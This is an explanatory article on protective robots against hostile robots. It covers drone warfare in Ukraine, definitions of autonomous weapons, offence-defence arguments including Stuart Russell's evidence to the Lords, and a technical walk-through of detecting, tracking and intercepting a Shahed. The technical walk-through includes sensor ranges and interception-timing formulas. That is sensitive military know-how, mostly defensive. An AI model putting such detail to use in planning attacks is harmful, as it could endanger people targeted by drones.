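# Protective Robots Against Hostile Robots: Offence, Defence and Machine-on-Machine Conflict

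## What protective and hostile robots are

A hostile robot is a machine that someone sends to harm people or the things they depend on. A person may steer it remotely until it strikes, software may take over for part of the journey, or it may operate entirely on its own after launch. A protective robot is a machine used to stop hostile robots before they do harm. Both kinds can operate on land, on water or in the air. Most of the evidence about how they fare against each other comes from drones, because only drones now fight other robots in large numbers.

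A one-way attack drone destroys itself when it hits its target. The best known is the Iranian Shahed, from which Russia developed its own Geran series. An interceptor drone is a small aircraft that destroys or disables another drone in flight, usually by ramming it or setting off a small charge. Ukraine flies interceptors against Russian attack drones.

### The proposal

The proposal to build robots that stop hostile robots assumes that hostile robots are coming anyway, and recent events mostly support that assumption. Governments have discussed rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference in Geneva ended in November 2026 with an agreement to continue work for another two years but no decision to negotiate binding rules, according to Anews' *Why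 is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Armed forces have not waited for such rules, and on 30 September the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to supply robotic weapons across the services. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters story on the announcement, includes an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine.

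The premise has a weakness, though. In evidence to a House of Lords inquiry, published as the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, conceded that nobody can stop the spread of software able to direct such a weapon. He thought a ban could still prevent mass production, because a factory making millions of weapons is hard to hide, and a group converting small numbers of civilian drones gains little from autonomy. So a treaty might limit how many autonomous weapons a defender faces. It would not cover piloted drones, which make up most of the drones in use now and which no government proposes to give up.

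If the premise holds, the case for defending with machines is fairly strong. People cannot counter small, fast machines one by one, and armies have too few expensive missiles to fire one at every cheap drone. A protective machine can match the attacker's speed, factories can produce it in similar numbers, and no soldier dies when it crashes. A state can also begin alone, since building a defence doesn't require the enemy's agreement.

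US policy already reflects this view. In a memorandum of 5 November, Hegseth called small unmanned systems "the defining threat of our time" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The memorandum requires officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction".

The idea of countering a cheap swarm with similar weapons has a precedent. In the late nineteenth century some naval theorists, especially the French Jeune École, expected small, fast torpedo boats to put an end to the large warships of powers such as Britain. *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone?*, an article on whether autonomy favours weak or strong armies, describes how navies instead fitted their big ships with torpedo nets and quick-firing guns, and built a new type of ship, the destroyer, which used the torpedo boat's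 own advantages of small size and speed against it. The destroyer is about the closest historical parallel to an interceptor drone. The article also lists weapons that countermeasures failed to keep up with, including advanced ballistic missiles and US nuclear missile submarines, so the precedent shows only that this kind of response can work.

### Degrees of autonomy

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) gives nearly the same definition, as does the provisional *Rolling text* (2025) of the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), which covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A weapon counts as autonomous if it picks the target itself, regardless of whether it uses artificial intelligence.

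The piloted drone is at one end of the range. An operator watches video from its camera and steers it for the whole flight. This requires a radio or satellite link, and both armies in Ukraine work hard to jam such links.

Jamming has pushed designers towards machines that are autonomous only in the last seconds. Ukrainian crews call the function "target lock". UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, says that a person finds and chooses a target, then marks it for the drone's camera and guidance software. The software corrects the course to keep the target in view, and if the link fails, the drone carries on towards it. Target lock also helps when the link fails without jamming. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that a steep dive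 can be enough to break the satellite connection on one model. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) describes a Ukrainian drone that hit what was probably a Russian tank in this way in November 2025, after losing contact with its operator. The Department of Defense would class the drone as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target.

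Fully autonomous weapons also exist. Israel's Harpy has been able to search out and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* treats it as arguably autonomous under the American definition. Russia's V2U, which appeared in early 2025, is the most discussed recent case. Ukrainian analysts who took apart recovered examples found a small Nvidia computer for running AI software, and Salon reports that the variants recovered in late 2025 no longer carried the communications equipment an operator would use to control them. This is good evidence of how the V2U is designed, but it is harder to know how often it has chosen its own target in combat.

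The boundaries are unclear in practice. In July 2026 Russian operators chose a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia as the target area, and software on the drone chose the final point of aim; the strike killed three civilians. Anduril, an American arms company, sells a drone called the Altius that can reportedly find and track targets by itself, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. Just Security sensibly concludes that autonomy depends on what an army permits as well as on what the machine can do. The article also describes a case that the American definitions leave open. An operator orders a swarm to attack a particular formation of tanks, which counts as a human selection. If the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, it is unclear whether a person selected those tanks.

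Most fighting drones still have human pilots. Nobody has reliable counts, but Salon cites reports suggesting that drones with autonomous functions are a small percentage of the millions the two sides have deployed. Zhluktenko said that every system now on the battlefield keeps a person largely in control, which fits what is known of Ukraine's drones better than it fits the V2U. A specialist interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* did not expect drones to stop needing operators even in the medium term, because an error may occur on a long flight alone and the drone may then endanger friendly troops or civilians.

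A defender can stop a piloted drone by cutting its link to the pilot. This does much less against a drone that has already locked on to its target, and nothing against one that never had a link. As attacking drones become more autonomous, defenders therefore have to rely more on physically hitting them.

### Protective machines before drones

Machines that defend people against other machines have been in service for decades. *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, a briefing by Canning, an engineer at a US Navy weapons laboratory, lists several. The Aegis system on American warships has a mode that handles an air attack from first detection to the decision whether to fire again, without a human operating the controls. The Patriot air-defence system also has a fully automatic mode.

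The clearest example is the close-in weapon, a gun that is a ship's last defence against missiles that have got past its other defences. The American Phalanx, in service since 1980, combines a 20-millimetre rapid-fire gun with its own radar. The radar searches the sky and detects an object, and the computer determines whether it is a threat. If it is, the gun tracks it and opens fire. The system then assesses whether it has destroyed the target and ceases fire. On older ships, separate crews and devices performed these steps. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain, and CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes how the US military automated the steps one by one until some weapons could perform them all.

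Active protection systems do a similar job for tanks and other vehicles. Sensors on the hull, usually radar, detect an approaching rocket or missile. A computer works out within a fraction of a second whether the projectile will hit. If so, the system fires a countermeasure that breaks it up or deflects it just before it reaches the vehicle.

Militaries let these robots fire on their own because there is so little time to respond. In a Patriot example from Canning's briefing, the radar detects a missile fifty miles away, travelling at roughly a mile a second, which leaves the defenders less than a minute for the whole response. A ship's gun or a tank's launcher has far less time. Human control also becomes harder to maintain as the number of robots grows. Canning complained that tying one human operator to every armed robot was a "performance- and cost-killer" for any force that wanted to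 use many of them.

Governments have long treated this kind of automatic defence as a special case. Under the 2023 directive, an autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials before formal development, and from three again before it enters service. The Department of Defense waives that review for weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, if they target equipment and an operator can stop them. A White House memorandum has since ordered an update of the directive, so the exemption may change.

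The current proposal adds reach. A Phalanx defends the ship that carries it. In the more ambitious versions of the proposal, protective robots would fly out from their base to meet the attacker and cover power stations, towns or a whole front line.

### Offence and defence at three levels

Whether protective robots would help depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is how much a defender must spend to stop an attack relative to what the attacker spends on it. If a raid costs one million dollars and stopping it costs three million, the balance favours the attacker by three to one. However, people who argue about the balance are often asking different questions.

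For a single engagement, such as a defender trying to bring down a drone approaching a power station, the relevant facts are the price of the drone, the price of whatever the defender fires, and how often the defender's shots hit.

In a campaign, which may last for months or years, the side that wins most engagements may still lose. The outcome also depends on factories, trained crews, how quickly each side adapts, and the damage done by the few machines that get through. It can even be hard to say who is attacking. *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone?* points out that the labels "attacker" and "defender" work badly in guerrilla wars, where no side clearly holds the ground and the weaker side fights by ambush.

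In relations between states, the question is whether a new weapon makes it cheaper or safer to start a war, and whether its owner's neighbours have reason to fear it. They may arm in response to steps the owner took only for its own safety, a problem theorists call the security dilemma.

The same machine can be defensive at one level and offensive at another. An active protection system on a tank is purely defensive in the engagement, since it acts only after somebody has fired at the vehicle. But if the tank belongs to an invading army and the country under invasion relies on anti-tank missiles, the system helps the invasion. Kallenborn's *Swords and Shields* makes this point about both active protection systems and close-in guns, whose tactical defence "may support strategic offense" by shielding an invader from the defender's fire. Likewise, an interceptor drone can protect a hospital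 or an armoured column.

Keeping the levels apart also resolves some apparent contradictions. Kallenborn suggests that autonomous weapons may favour defence, because a defensive weapon need not move and so costs less, but may also favour offence, because a government that risks fewer soldiers may go to war more readily. Both can be true, since the first claim is about the cost of fighting and the second is about the decision to fight. The saving applies to mines and fixed guns, but protective robots such as interceptor drones get little of it because they have to fly, often faster than their targets.

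### Machines that target only machines

Much of the opposition to autonomous weapons is a moral objection to software deciding to kill a person. Ahead of the Geneva conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, warned of unlawful killings, biased algorithms and having no one to hold responsible. Under the laws of war, commanders must tell civilians from combatants and weigh harm to civilians against military gain. Russell told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that this weighing depends so much on context that engineers would struggle even to test a machine's ability to do it.

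Canning concluded in his briefing that the answer was to "let the machines target machines – not people". Under his scheme, an autonomous weapon would attack the bow or the arrow, and a human would decide whether to attack the archer. He compared this to landmines, where anti-personnel mines have provoked a worldwide campaign but anti-tank mines have caused much less dispute. An earlier version of the Department of Defense directive made the same distinction, allowing supervised autonomous weapons for local defence "with the exception of selecting humans as targets".

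The scheme works much better for arrows (the munitions) than for bows (the weapons people operate). A rifle usually has a soldier holding it and a tank has a crew, and Canning admitted that people might still die as a secondary consequence. A one-way attack drone has nobody aboard, and its pilot, if it has one, is far away. An interceptor can ram it without any machine deciding to kill a person. The hard judgement about civilians also narrows to where the wreckage will fall.

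Several prominent critics of autonomous weapons propose limits that leave room for robots that target other machines. *Target profiles* (2020), by Article 36, a British group that works on weapons law, proposes banning systems that would target people. Russell said that he saw no good case for lethal anti-personnel weapons and that "different arguments" apply to larger ones such as submarines and fighter aircraft. Still, a protective robot that selects its own targets is an autonomous weapon, and some objections apply whatever it targets. Article 36 would also prohibit systems whose users cannot effectively understand the conditions under which the systems will apply force, and Stop Killer Robots wants to ban systems that people cannot meaningfully control. Either rule could cover an interceptor that its users understand poorly.

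The moral advantage also depends on the machine identifying its targets correctly. An air-defence weapon that mistakes an airliner for a missile can kill everyone on board, whatever its designers intended.

If protective robots can meet that condition, they have a better moral claim than most weapons, and the remaining doubts are practical. The first is whether one machine can reliably find and stop another when the attacker may be using the same motors, chips and software and chooses the time and place. The second is how much the defence costs compared with the attack. The third is whether a working defence would make rivals feel less need to arm or lead them to build more of the machines it is meant to stop.

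## What attacker and defender share, and what stays unequal

One reason for optimism about protective robots is that both sides can buy the same technology. A factory that makes motors for attack drones can make them for interceptors, and engineers can retrain software that recognises tanks to recognise aircraft. Set out in steps, the symmetry argument runs:

1. Attackers and defenders can obtain the same airframes, sensors, software and factories.
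2. Any gain in hostile robots is therefore available to protective robots.
3. Defence can therefore keep pace with attack.

Muehlhauser, who writes about AI risk, quotes the computer scientist Yann LeCun as saying, half-jokingly, that a program built only to destroy a hostile, uncontrolled AI would beat it if both had the same computing resources.

States with money and industry have roughly equal access to the technology. Kallenborn argues in *Swords and Shields* that engineers can add autonomy to virtually any weapon, so the advances behind a swarm meant to overwhelm air defences can also improve those defences. Access is less equal for poorer fighters. *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone?* points out that the basic AI models may be public, but good performance in combat depends on specialised training data that is not public. An insurgent group may also struggle to buy or smuggle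 good components in large numbers without being detected.

Access to the same components doesn't ensure that two sides keep pace with each other, because one side may get much more use from them. For example, target lock software lets an attack drone finish its run after losing contact with its pilot. An interceptor can use similar software to finish a chase, but the attacker's version also makes jamming much less useful, and jamming was one of the few defences that worked on many drones at once. *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone?* gives an older example, the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile that matters a great deal to a force whose enemy has helicopters but very little to one whose enemy has none.

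The conclusion follows only if each improvement helps with stopping drones as much as with attacking, and if defenders can field it as quickly as attackers can and in the numbers their task requires. The outcome also depends on how effective the defence is at the start, because one that stops half the drones sent against it and then keeps pace perfectly will still miss the other half.

Still, the argument is a fair reply to people who make the opposite mistake. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through", and eight years later radar helped to defeat the German air force over Britain. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), in *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, find Baldwin's error in many warnings about future drones. The people giving these warnings imagine better drones but unchanged air defences, although better sensors and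 machine learning would improve both. The criticism is sound, but the study covers only drones above 600 kilograms, which leaves out the Shahed and everything smaller. It also examines whether drones can get through modern defences, but not what it costs to stop them. Keeping pace can be very expensive. Wartime research on radar cost about $2.5 billion, according to figures cited by Calcara and colleagues, more than the $2 billion spent on the atomic bomb.

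### The sole ownership fallacy

In evidence to the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee in June 2023, Russell said that much of the discussion of autonomous weapons assumes that only one's own armed forces, and perhaps those of allies, will have them. He calls this the "sole ownership fallacy". The assumption held for quite some time with the Predator, an American armed drone, but it leaves out opponents and non-state groups. One of his examples was the constant claim that autonomous weapons keep "our" soldiers out of harm's way. They do so only while nobody else has them. Once the enemy has them too, one's own soldiers face the danger that was meant for the enemy's.

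Russell supported this with the example of the piloted drones then flying in Ukraine. They attacked soldiers in trenches and also found targets for artillery, which could then aim much faster. He thought the drones were probably raising casualties among soldiers, and said that trenches were becoming less and less viable as protection. He had read of troops having to go underground to avoid being seen. The more recent estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties fits his account, though it doesn't show how many soldiers would have died in the same war without drones.

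A member at the session asked whether the benefits of AI outweigh the harms. Russell answered that when both sides have the weapons, "the military advantages are cancelled out". He added that the supposed gain in precision, which would mean fewer civilian deaths, "remains to be seen".

When two sides' advantages cancel out, people are still less safe than they were before either side had them. Suppose two armies each kill a hundred of the other's soldiers a day, and both then acquire a weapon that doubles the rate. Neither has gained on the other, but twice as many people die. An attack drone doesn't stop the other army's attack drones, so both sides remain exposed when both have them. Civilians are even worse off, since they own none of the weapons.

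The same reasoning supports protective robots. If both armies acquired machines that stopped half of the other's attacks, the balance between them would also stay the same, but fewer people would die. Russell was talking about weapons that attack people, so his point about cancellation does not count against machines that only intercept. His point is also too simple as a general rule because, like the symmetry argument, it depends on both sides benefiting equally from having the same weapons. The Stinger shows why they may not.

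Russell worried most about owners outside any balance between states. Autonomous weapons need no pilots, so a small group could launch as many as it could afford, conceivably millions. He compared the potential death toll to that of a hydrogen bomb and the likely spread to that of the AK-47, of which about 100 million are in non-government hands. He imagined that each weapon might cost as little as a landmine, about £6. These were guesses about a mass-produced weapon that nobody was yet selling. *Reith lectures miss the point in debate about AI in the military*, a University of Surrey response to Russell's BBC lectures, says it is unclear that small autonomous weapons are on a par with weapons of mass destruction.

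Russell also warned that developing autonomous weapons could make a powerful state less safe, and cited biological weapons as a precedent. By his account, biologists wrote to President Johnson to explain that a successful American biological weapons programme would produce cheap weapons that others would very likely turn on the United States. He separately criticised British policy, saying that if autonomous weapons can decide a war, it is "military suicide" to renounce them while opposing a treaty that would bind one's enemies.

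The World Economic Forum's *What if* (2015) contains an early form of the argument. If the United States keeps its freedom to build autonomous weapons, all other nations will build them too, just as a road becomes useless once everyone claims the freedom to drive on both sides of it. One possible reply is to make ownership deliberately less equal by allowing only some states to keep the weapons. Trager, in *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, suggests this kind of non-proliferation as an alternative to Russell's ban, since major powers do not agree to give up militarily important technology. It could reduce the danger from small groups, but it would do little for soldiers facing another major power. It would also be hard to apply to software, which, as Russell conceded, will spread whatever governments do.

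### What favours the attacker

An attacker chooses the time, place and method. The defender has to keep machines and crews ready every night, whether or not an attack comes, and at every site worth attacking, which affects how many it needs. *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone?* notes that states offer many more targets than insurgents do, including infrastructure, public officials and expensive military equipment. An attacker who can guess which sites the defender values most can attack a less valued one instead, or approach from a direction that the defender's radars cover badly.

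Range, weather and the position of the launch site limit this freedom, and a new method surprises people only once or twice. Preparation also exposes the attacker. Schneier's *Why Some Terrorist Attacks Succeed and Others Fail* summarises a 2007 Homeland Security Institute study of eight plots against aircraft and passenger trains. The study found that the factors with the most influence on the outcome came before the attack, among them the plotters' poor secrecy. Guards and checks at airports and stations worked best when combined with ways of detecting plots during planning. These findings apply more to small groups than to armies, which can prepare behind their own lines.

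Attackers can also tolerate more harm to the wrong people than defenders can. A weapon typically needs only "one 9 of reliability, if that", Russell told the Lords committee, meaning it works about 90% of the time. He put the figure for a self-driving car at eight nines, or 99.999999%. A protective robot may be very useful if it stops a hostile drone 90% of the time, but it must spare passing airliners far more reliably than that. Recognition software with a given error rate may therefore be good enough for an attacker but unusable for a defender.

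The law widens this gap because it mainly restrains those who obey it. Russell explained that a commander who launches a weapon known to be unable to tell targets apart deliberately chooses to attack indiscriminately. Legally, this differs from an honest mistake, and he thought the difference was one reason Western governments had moved slowly. The World Economic Forum article criticises supporters of autonomous weapons for assuming both that trained soldiers will break the rules of war so often that robots would do better, and that dictators and terrorists will never misuse the robots.

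Carelessness about targets most helps attackers who want to frighten a population or do not mind whom they hit. It does not help an army trying to destroy a particular radar or bridge, which wastes a drone each time the software chooses the wrong object.

### What favours the defender

A defender usually knows the ground. It can survey the likely approaches, put sensors on hills and tall buildings, and train its software on local weather and local aircraft. Kallenborn thinks the unreliability of autonomous weapons may favour defence, because defenders can more easily shape the surroundings to cause trouble for an attacking machine. He mentions the Uran-9, an uncrewed Russian combat vehicle that performed badly in Syria. It struggled to spot enemies more than 1.25 miles away, and its remote control had a much shorter range than expected. It also had unreliable suspension parts, though knowing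 the ground would not have fixed that problem.

Defenders can alter the targets as well. Russell described how someone who knows a weapon's recognition software could print a pattern on a tank that makes the software classify it as an ostrich, or a pattern on a lamp post that makes the weapon attack it as a tank. Attackers can try to fool an interceptor's camera the same way, but they have less room for patterns on a small aircraft than a defender has across a whole town.

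An attack drone has to carry enough fuel or battery for the entire journey, as well as its weapon, while an interceptor based near the target needs only enough fuel or battery for a brief chase. Designers can use the saved weight to make the interceptor faster, or leave it out to make the machine cheaper. But an interceptor with a short range protects only a small area.

The defender can also leave much of its equipment on the ground. A hostile drone carries its own sensors and power supply, while a protective one can take directions from a large radar and a computer connected to the electricity grid. Calcara and colleagues say that modern air defences combine data from many radars, on the ground and in aircraft, so one sensor may detect a target that another misses. They also cite an argument that sensors on land have a built-in advantage over aircraft, because the sky is a much simpler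 background than the ground. External power also makes it possible to use strong jammers, lasers and other directed-energy weapons. *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone?* raises the possibility that only such large, conspicuous systems will work well against big swarms. In that case, governments could defend themselves but insurgents generally could not. However, large systems are also targets, and Kallenborn notes that militaries are developing swarms to attack air defences.

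A one-way attack drone is lost after one flight, whether or not it hits anything, while some of the defender's machines, such as guns and jammers, can be used again the next night. An interceptor drone that rams its target is destroyed too, so interceptors can be reused mainly after false alarms and failed chases, and only if they can land safely.

Finally, a protective robot only needs to disable a machine, and breaking a propeller may be enough, whereas the hostile drone has to arrive intact and then do damage. The defender's legal path is also easier. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wants governments to require human control of autonomous weapons, but its *top myths and facts on human control of autonomous weapons* exempts missile defences and other systems aimed at equipment because their targets are not people. However, the defender's target is harder to hit. A power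 station stays in place, so an attacker can enter its coordinates in advance, while the interceptor has to hit something small that moves and may dodge.

### Does the attacker need only one success?

Many people think that all of this matters little, because a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once. The best-known version comes from the IRA, which told the British government after trying to kill Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, "We only have to be lucky once," as quoted in The Cipher Brief's *costs and consequences of counterterrorism*. The Washington Institute, a US think tank, made the same point about American counterterrorism eight years after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Programmers similarly say that a hacker needs to find just one flaw.

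The arithmetic behind the claim is correct. Suppose an attacker sends 100 machines, and the defence has the same independent chance, *s*, of stopping each one. The chance of stopping them all is *s*¹⁰⁰, which is small unless *s* is extremely close to 1. On average, 100 × (1 − *s*) machines get through.

| Chance of stopping each machine | Chance that at least one of 100 gets through | Average number that get through |
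|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.997% | 10 |
| 95% | 99.4% | 5 |
| 99% | 63% | 1 |
| 99.99% | 1% | 0.01 |

Raising a defence's interception rate from 90% to 95% achieves almost nothing if a single leaker means defeat, but it halves the damage if each leaker does a limited amount of harm. Real raids are more complicated, partly because an attacker can try to saturate the defence, but the value of the improvement still depends on how much harm each leaker does.

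The claim therefore holds when a single successful attack would be catastrophic and the attacker can try many times. Nuclear terrorism meets the first condition but probably not the second, because a terrorist group would be lucky to get even one nuclear weapon. The Claremont Review of Books connects the IRA's remark with the view, held by senior security officials and the investor Warren Buffett, that nuclear terrorism is "inevitable". But if a defence has a 90% chance of stopping a single attempt, the remaining 10% is an appalling risk, not a certainty.

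A single attempt also fails if any necessary stage of its plan fails. Potter's *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists* reviews a book by Michael Levi that treats defence as a system of many layers and sets out the obstacles a nuclear plot would have to overcome. A plot with five necessary stages, each with a 90% chance of working, succeeds 59% of the time. If defenders reduce the chance for each stage to 70%, the plot succeeds only 17% of the time. For drones, the stages might include obtaining parts, reaching a launch site, navigating, getting past the interceptors and finding the target. The benefit of layers is smaller if a single problem, such as thick fog, blinds several of them at once.

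Most one-way attack drones, like the small weapons in Russell's scenario, differ sharply from nuclear weapons because they are numerous and each does limited harm. The total effect of Russell's weapons might equal that of a hydrogen bomb, but a defence that stopped nine-tenths of them would prevent roughly nine-tenths of the deaths, whereas a single bomb cannot be partly stopped. Although his comparison fits the scale of the danger, it misleads about how useful a partial defence would be.

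Security specialists in other fields have reached a similar position. War on the Rocks' *Cyber Security as Counter-Terrorism* defines success as competing more effectively, without any guarantee against loss, and recommends concentrating the best defences on what attackers value most. Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, rejects the programmers' version of the claim and treats security as a matter of economics. He admits that a defender who takes this approach but misjudges the attacker may feel secure without being so. For example, a defence planned against amateurs will do badly against a state intelligence service.

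Defenders can also reduce the harm from attacks that get through. The Washington Institute followed its warning with advice to prepare for successful attacks. Against drones, that could mean building shelters, keeping spare transformers, or splitting up a large ammunition store. Such measures can limit the damage from a hit that would otherwise be disastrous. They help less when an attacker mainly wants fear or publicity, since a single strike on a capital may achieve that with little physical damage.

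### What autonomy changes

Autonomy removes the need for one pilot per machine on both sides. This helps a defender who is short of trained crews, but the attacker still decides where to send the extra machines. The other effects of autonomy depend on where each advantage comes from. The entries below are judgements based on how each advantage works, because most drones used in combat so far had human pilots.

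| Inequality | Favours | Effect of autonomy | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of time, place and method | Attacker | Enlarges | One group can strike more places at once without finding more pilots |
| Needing one success | Attacker | Enlarges where one leaker is catastrophic | More machines mean more attempts |
| Tolerance of indiscriminate harm | Attacker | Enlarges | A careless attacker can use error-prone software that a careful defender cannot |
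| Known ground | Defender | Shrinks | Better navigation and recognition help a machine in unfamiliar places, though decoys may still fool it |
| Short range | Defender | Little change | Fuel and distance matter as much as before |
| External power, used for jamming | Defender | Shrinks | A drone without a control link gives the jammer less to disrupt |
| External sensors | Defender | Enlarges | Software can combine data from more sensors, faster than a crew could |
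| Reusable machines | Defender | Little change | Reuse depends mainly on how the machine stops its target |
| Needing only to disable a machine | Defender | Enlarges | Commanders can let software decide to fire more readily when nobody is aboard the target |

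## How one machine finds, identifies and stops another

Suppose a Shahed is flying towards a power station at night. The defenders have a radar, some cameras and microphones, and a crew with interceptor drones. They have to detect the Shahed, track it, identify it, decide to attack it, launch an interceptor, steer the interceptor to it and damage it badly enough to stop it. Like a plot with many stages, this defence is fragile because every step has to succeed. If each of the seven steps succeeds 95% of the time, all seven succeed only about 70% of the time. Delay matters as much as error, because the Shahed keeps flying while the crew works.

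### Detection

A radar sends out radio pulses and receives their echoes. A computer works out where an object is from the timing and direction of each echo. The echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so an object twice as far away returns a sixteenth of the signal, and one that reflects a hundredth as much can be detected only out to about a third of the distance.

Engineers express how strongly an object reflects radar as its radar cross-section, an area in square metres. *Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026), a survey of wireless systems for low-flying aircraft, puts most small drones below 0.01 square metres. A radar that can detect an object of one square metre at 20 km would detect such a drone only within about 6 km. The survey also cites tests by the UK Civil Aviation Authority in which standard airport radar could not reliably track small quadcopters (drones with four rotors)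 beyond 500 metres.

A drone is even harder to detect when it flies low and slowly. Hills and buildings hide it, and radar echoes from the ground can mask its own. Radars commonly filter out ground echoes by discarding anything that barely moves, but this can also remove a hovering drone. A radar set to keep slow objects also picks up birds. A Shahed is larger and faster than a quadcopter, so it benefits little from these limitations, but it can still approach behind high ground.

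Other sensors cover some of these gaps. The ranges in the table come from the Congressional Budget Office's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a July 2026 analysis for the US Congress. They apply to drones under 600 pounds and are approximate, because terrain and weather change them a lot.

| Sensor | Approximate range | Main strength | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 10 km | Measures distance and direction, day or night | Low flight, hovering, birds |
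| Radio receiver | 4 km | Can often recognise the type of drone from its signals | Drones that transmit nothing; crowded radio bands |
| Visible-light camera | 3 km | Shows shape and markings | Darkness, fog, anything blocking the view |
| Thermal camera | 2 km | Works without light | Rain, smoke, a background as warm as the drone |
| Microphones | Short | Distinguish propellers from birds; transmit nothing | Wind, traffic, several drones at once |

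Radio receivers can find a drone even before take-off if its transmitter is on (Kallenborn and Plichta, *Breaking the Shield*, 2024). Microphones are most useful against a drone that gives off no radio signal. They are cheap, but laboratory tests may overstate their accuracy. *EchoHawk* (2026), which describes an acoustic detector, warns against using recordings from the same session for both training and testing, because the detector can then score well by recognising the session's background noise.

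Most specialists recommend combining sensors. A computer can merge the raw data, or each sensor's software can analyse its own data first and the computer can then combine the results. *Intelligent Multimodal Multi-Sensor Fusion-Based UAV Identification, Localization, and Countermeasures* (2025) predicts gains in range, accuracy and resistance to jamming. The gains are largest when the sensors fail for different reasons. Combining both kinds of camera helps little in fog, for example, because it blinds both.

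### Tracking and identification

A single detection gives the object's position at one moment. The tracking computer joins a series of detections into a path and uses the path to estimate the object's speed and next position. Many systems use a Kalman filter, which predicts the next position, compares the prediction with the next measurement and corrects the prediction by a fraction of the difference. The fraction is larger when the measurements are less noisy.

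Tracking fails when the object moves in a way the prediction didn't allow for. Rockets and mortar shells follow regular paths, but a small drone may stop, hover and leave in another direction, so tracking one requires different software, according to the Congressional Budget Office. A Shahed on a straight course is much easier to track, but if it passes behind a hill, the computer may lose it or assign the next echo to a different aircraft.

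Defenders use an object's track and any images, sounds or radio signals to give it a label such as hostile, friendly or harmless. Ten minutes of flight at 185 km/h rules out a bird, but the object could still be a light aircraft, a friendly drone or a cheap decoy. A camera may identify it, but only at short range. A missing identification signal doesn't prove that the object is hostile, because its transmitter may be broken. Requiring more certainty before acting saves interceptors and protects friendly aircraft, but it also lets more attackers through.

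### Decision, launch and the time budget

The person or computer that decides on an attack needs the target's label and predicted path, the position of friendly aircraft and a list of weapons within reach. That person or computer then assigns one of those weapons to the target, but the order may come too late, or the weapon may be unable to reach the target in time. Machine-gun crews have the least time. Faster Russian drones can cut their reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026).

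When ordered to launch, the crew sends the interceptor roughly towards the point where it is predicted to meet its target. A flat battery, strong wind or a broken control link can prevent this. Many of Ukraine's faster interceptors rely on Starshield, an American military satellite service, which was disrupted for ten days in October 2026, according to Antena 3's *Ucraina doboară până la 80% din dronele rusești cu reacție*.

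A simple formula gives the cost of delay. Suppose the interceptor starts at the power station and flies straight at the incoming drone. If *D* is the distance at which the radar detects the drone, *t* the delay before launch, *T* the target's speed and *I* the interceptor's speed, they meet at a distance *d* from the power station:

*d* = *I* × (*D* − *T* × *t*) / (*I* + *T*)

*Shahed interceptor with auto-guidance*, from the Ukrainian manufacturer Zirka, gives a Shahed's speed as 185 km/h. If radar detects the Shahed 20 km out and the crew needs one minute to launch, the drone covers about 3 km in that time and is 17 km away at launch. An interceptor flying towards it at 280 km/h closes the gap at a combined 465 km/h and meets it after 2 minutes 11 seconds, about 10 km out.

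If the interceptor misses, the Shahed is still more than three minutes from its target. The interceptor is 95 km/h faster, so it can turn and chase the Shahed. Suppose the turn takes ten seconds and leaves the interceptor 1 km behind. It catches up in another 38 seconds, when the Shahed is still more than 7 km from the power station.

Now suppose the target is a jet-powered drone flying at 550 km/h. It covers 9 km during the minute before launch, and the interceptor meets it less than 4 km from the power station, 24 seconds before it would arrive. The target is almost twice as fast as the interceptor, which therefore cannot chase it after a miss and gets no second attempt. If each attempt independently has a 60% chance of success, a second attempt would raise the overall chance of stopping the target to 84%.

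| Target speed | Interceptor speed | Detection distance | Delay | Meeting point | Time left before arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 185 km/h | 280 km/h | 20 km | 60 s | 10.2 km | 198 s |
| 550 km/h | 280 km/h | 20 km | 60 s | 3.7 km | 24 s |
| 550 km/h | 354 km/h | 20 km | 60 s | 4.2 km | 28 s |
| 550 km/h | 280 km/h | 20 km | 20 s | 5.7 km | 37 s |
| 550 km/h | 280 km/h | 40 km | 60 s | 10.4 km | 68 s |

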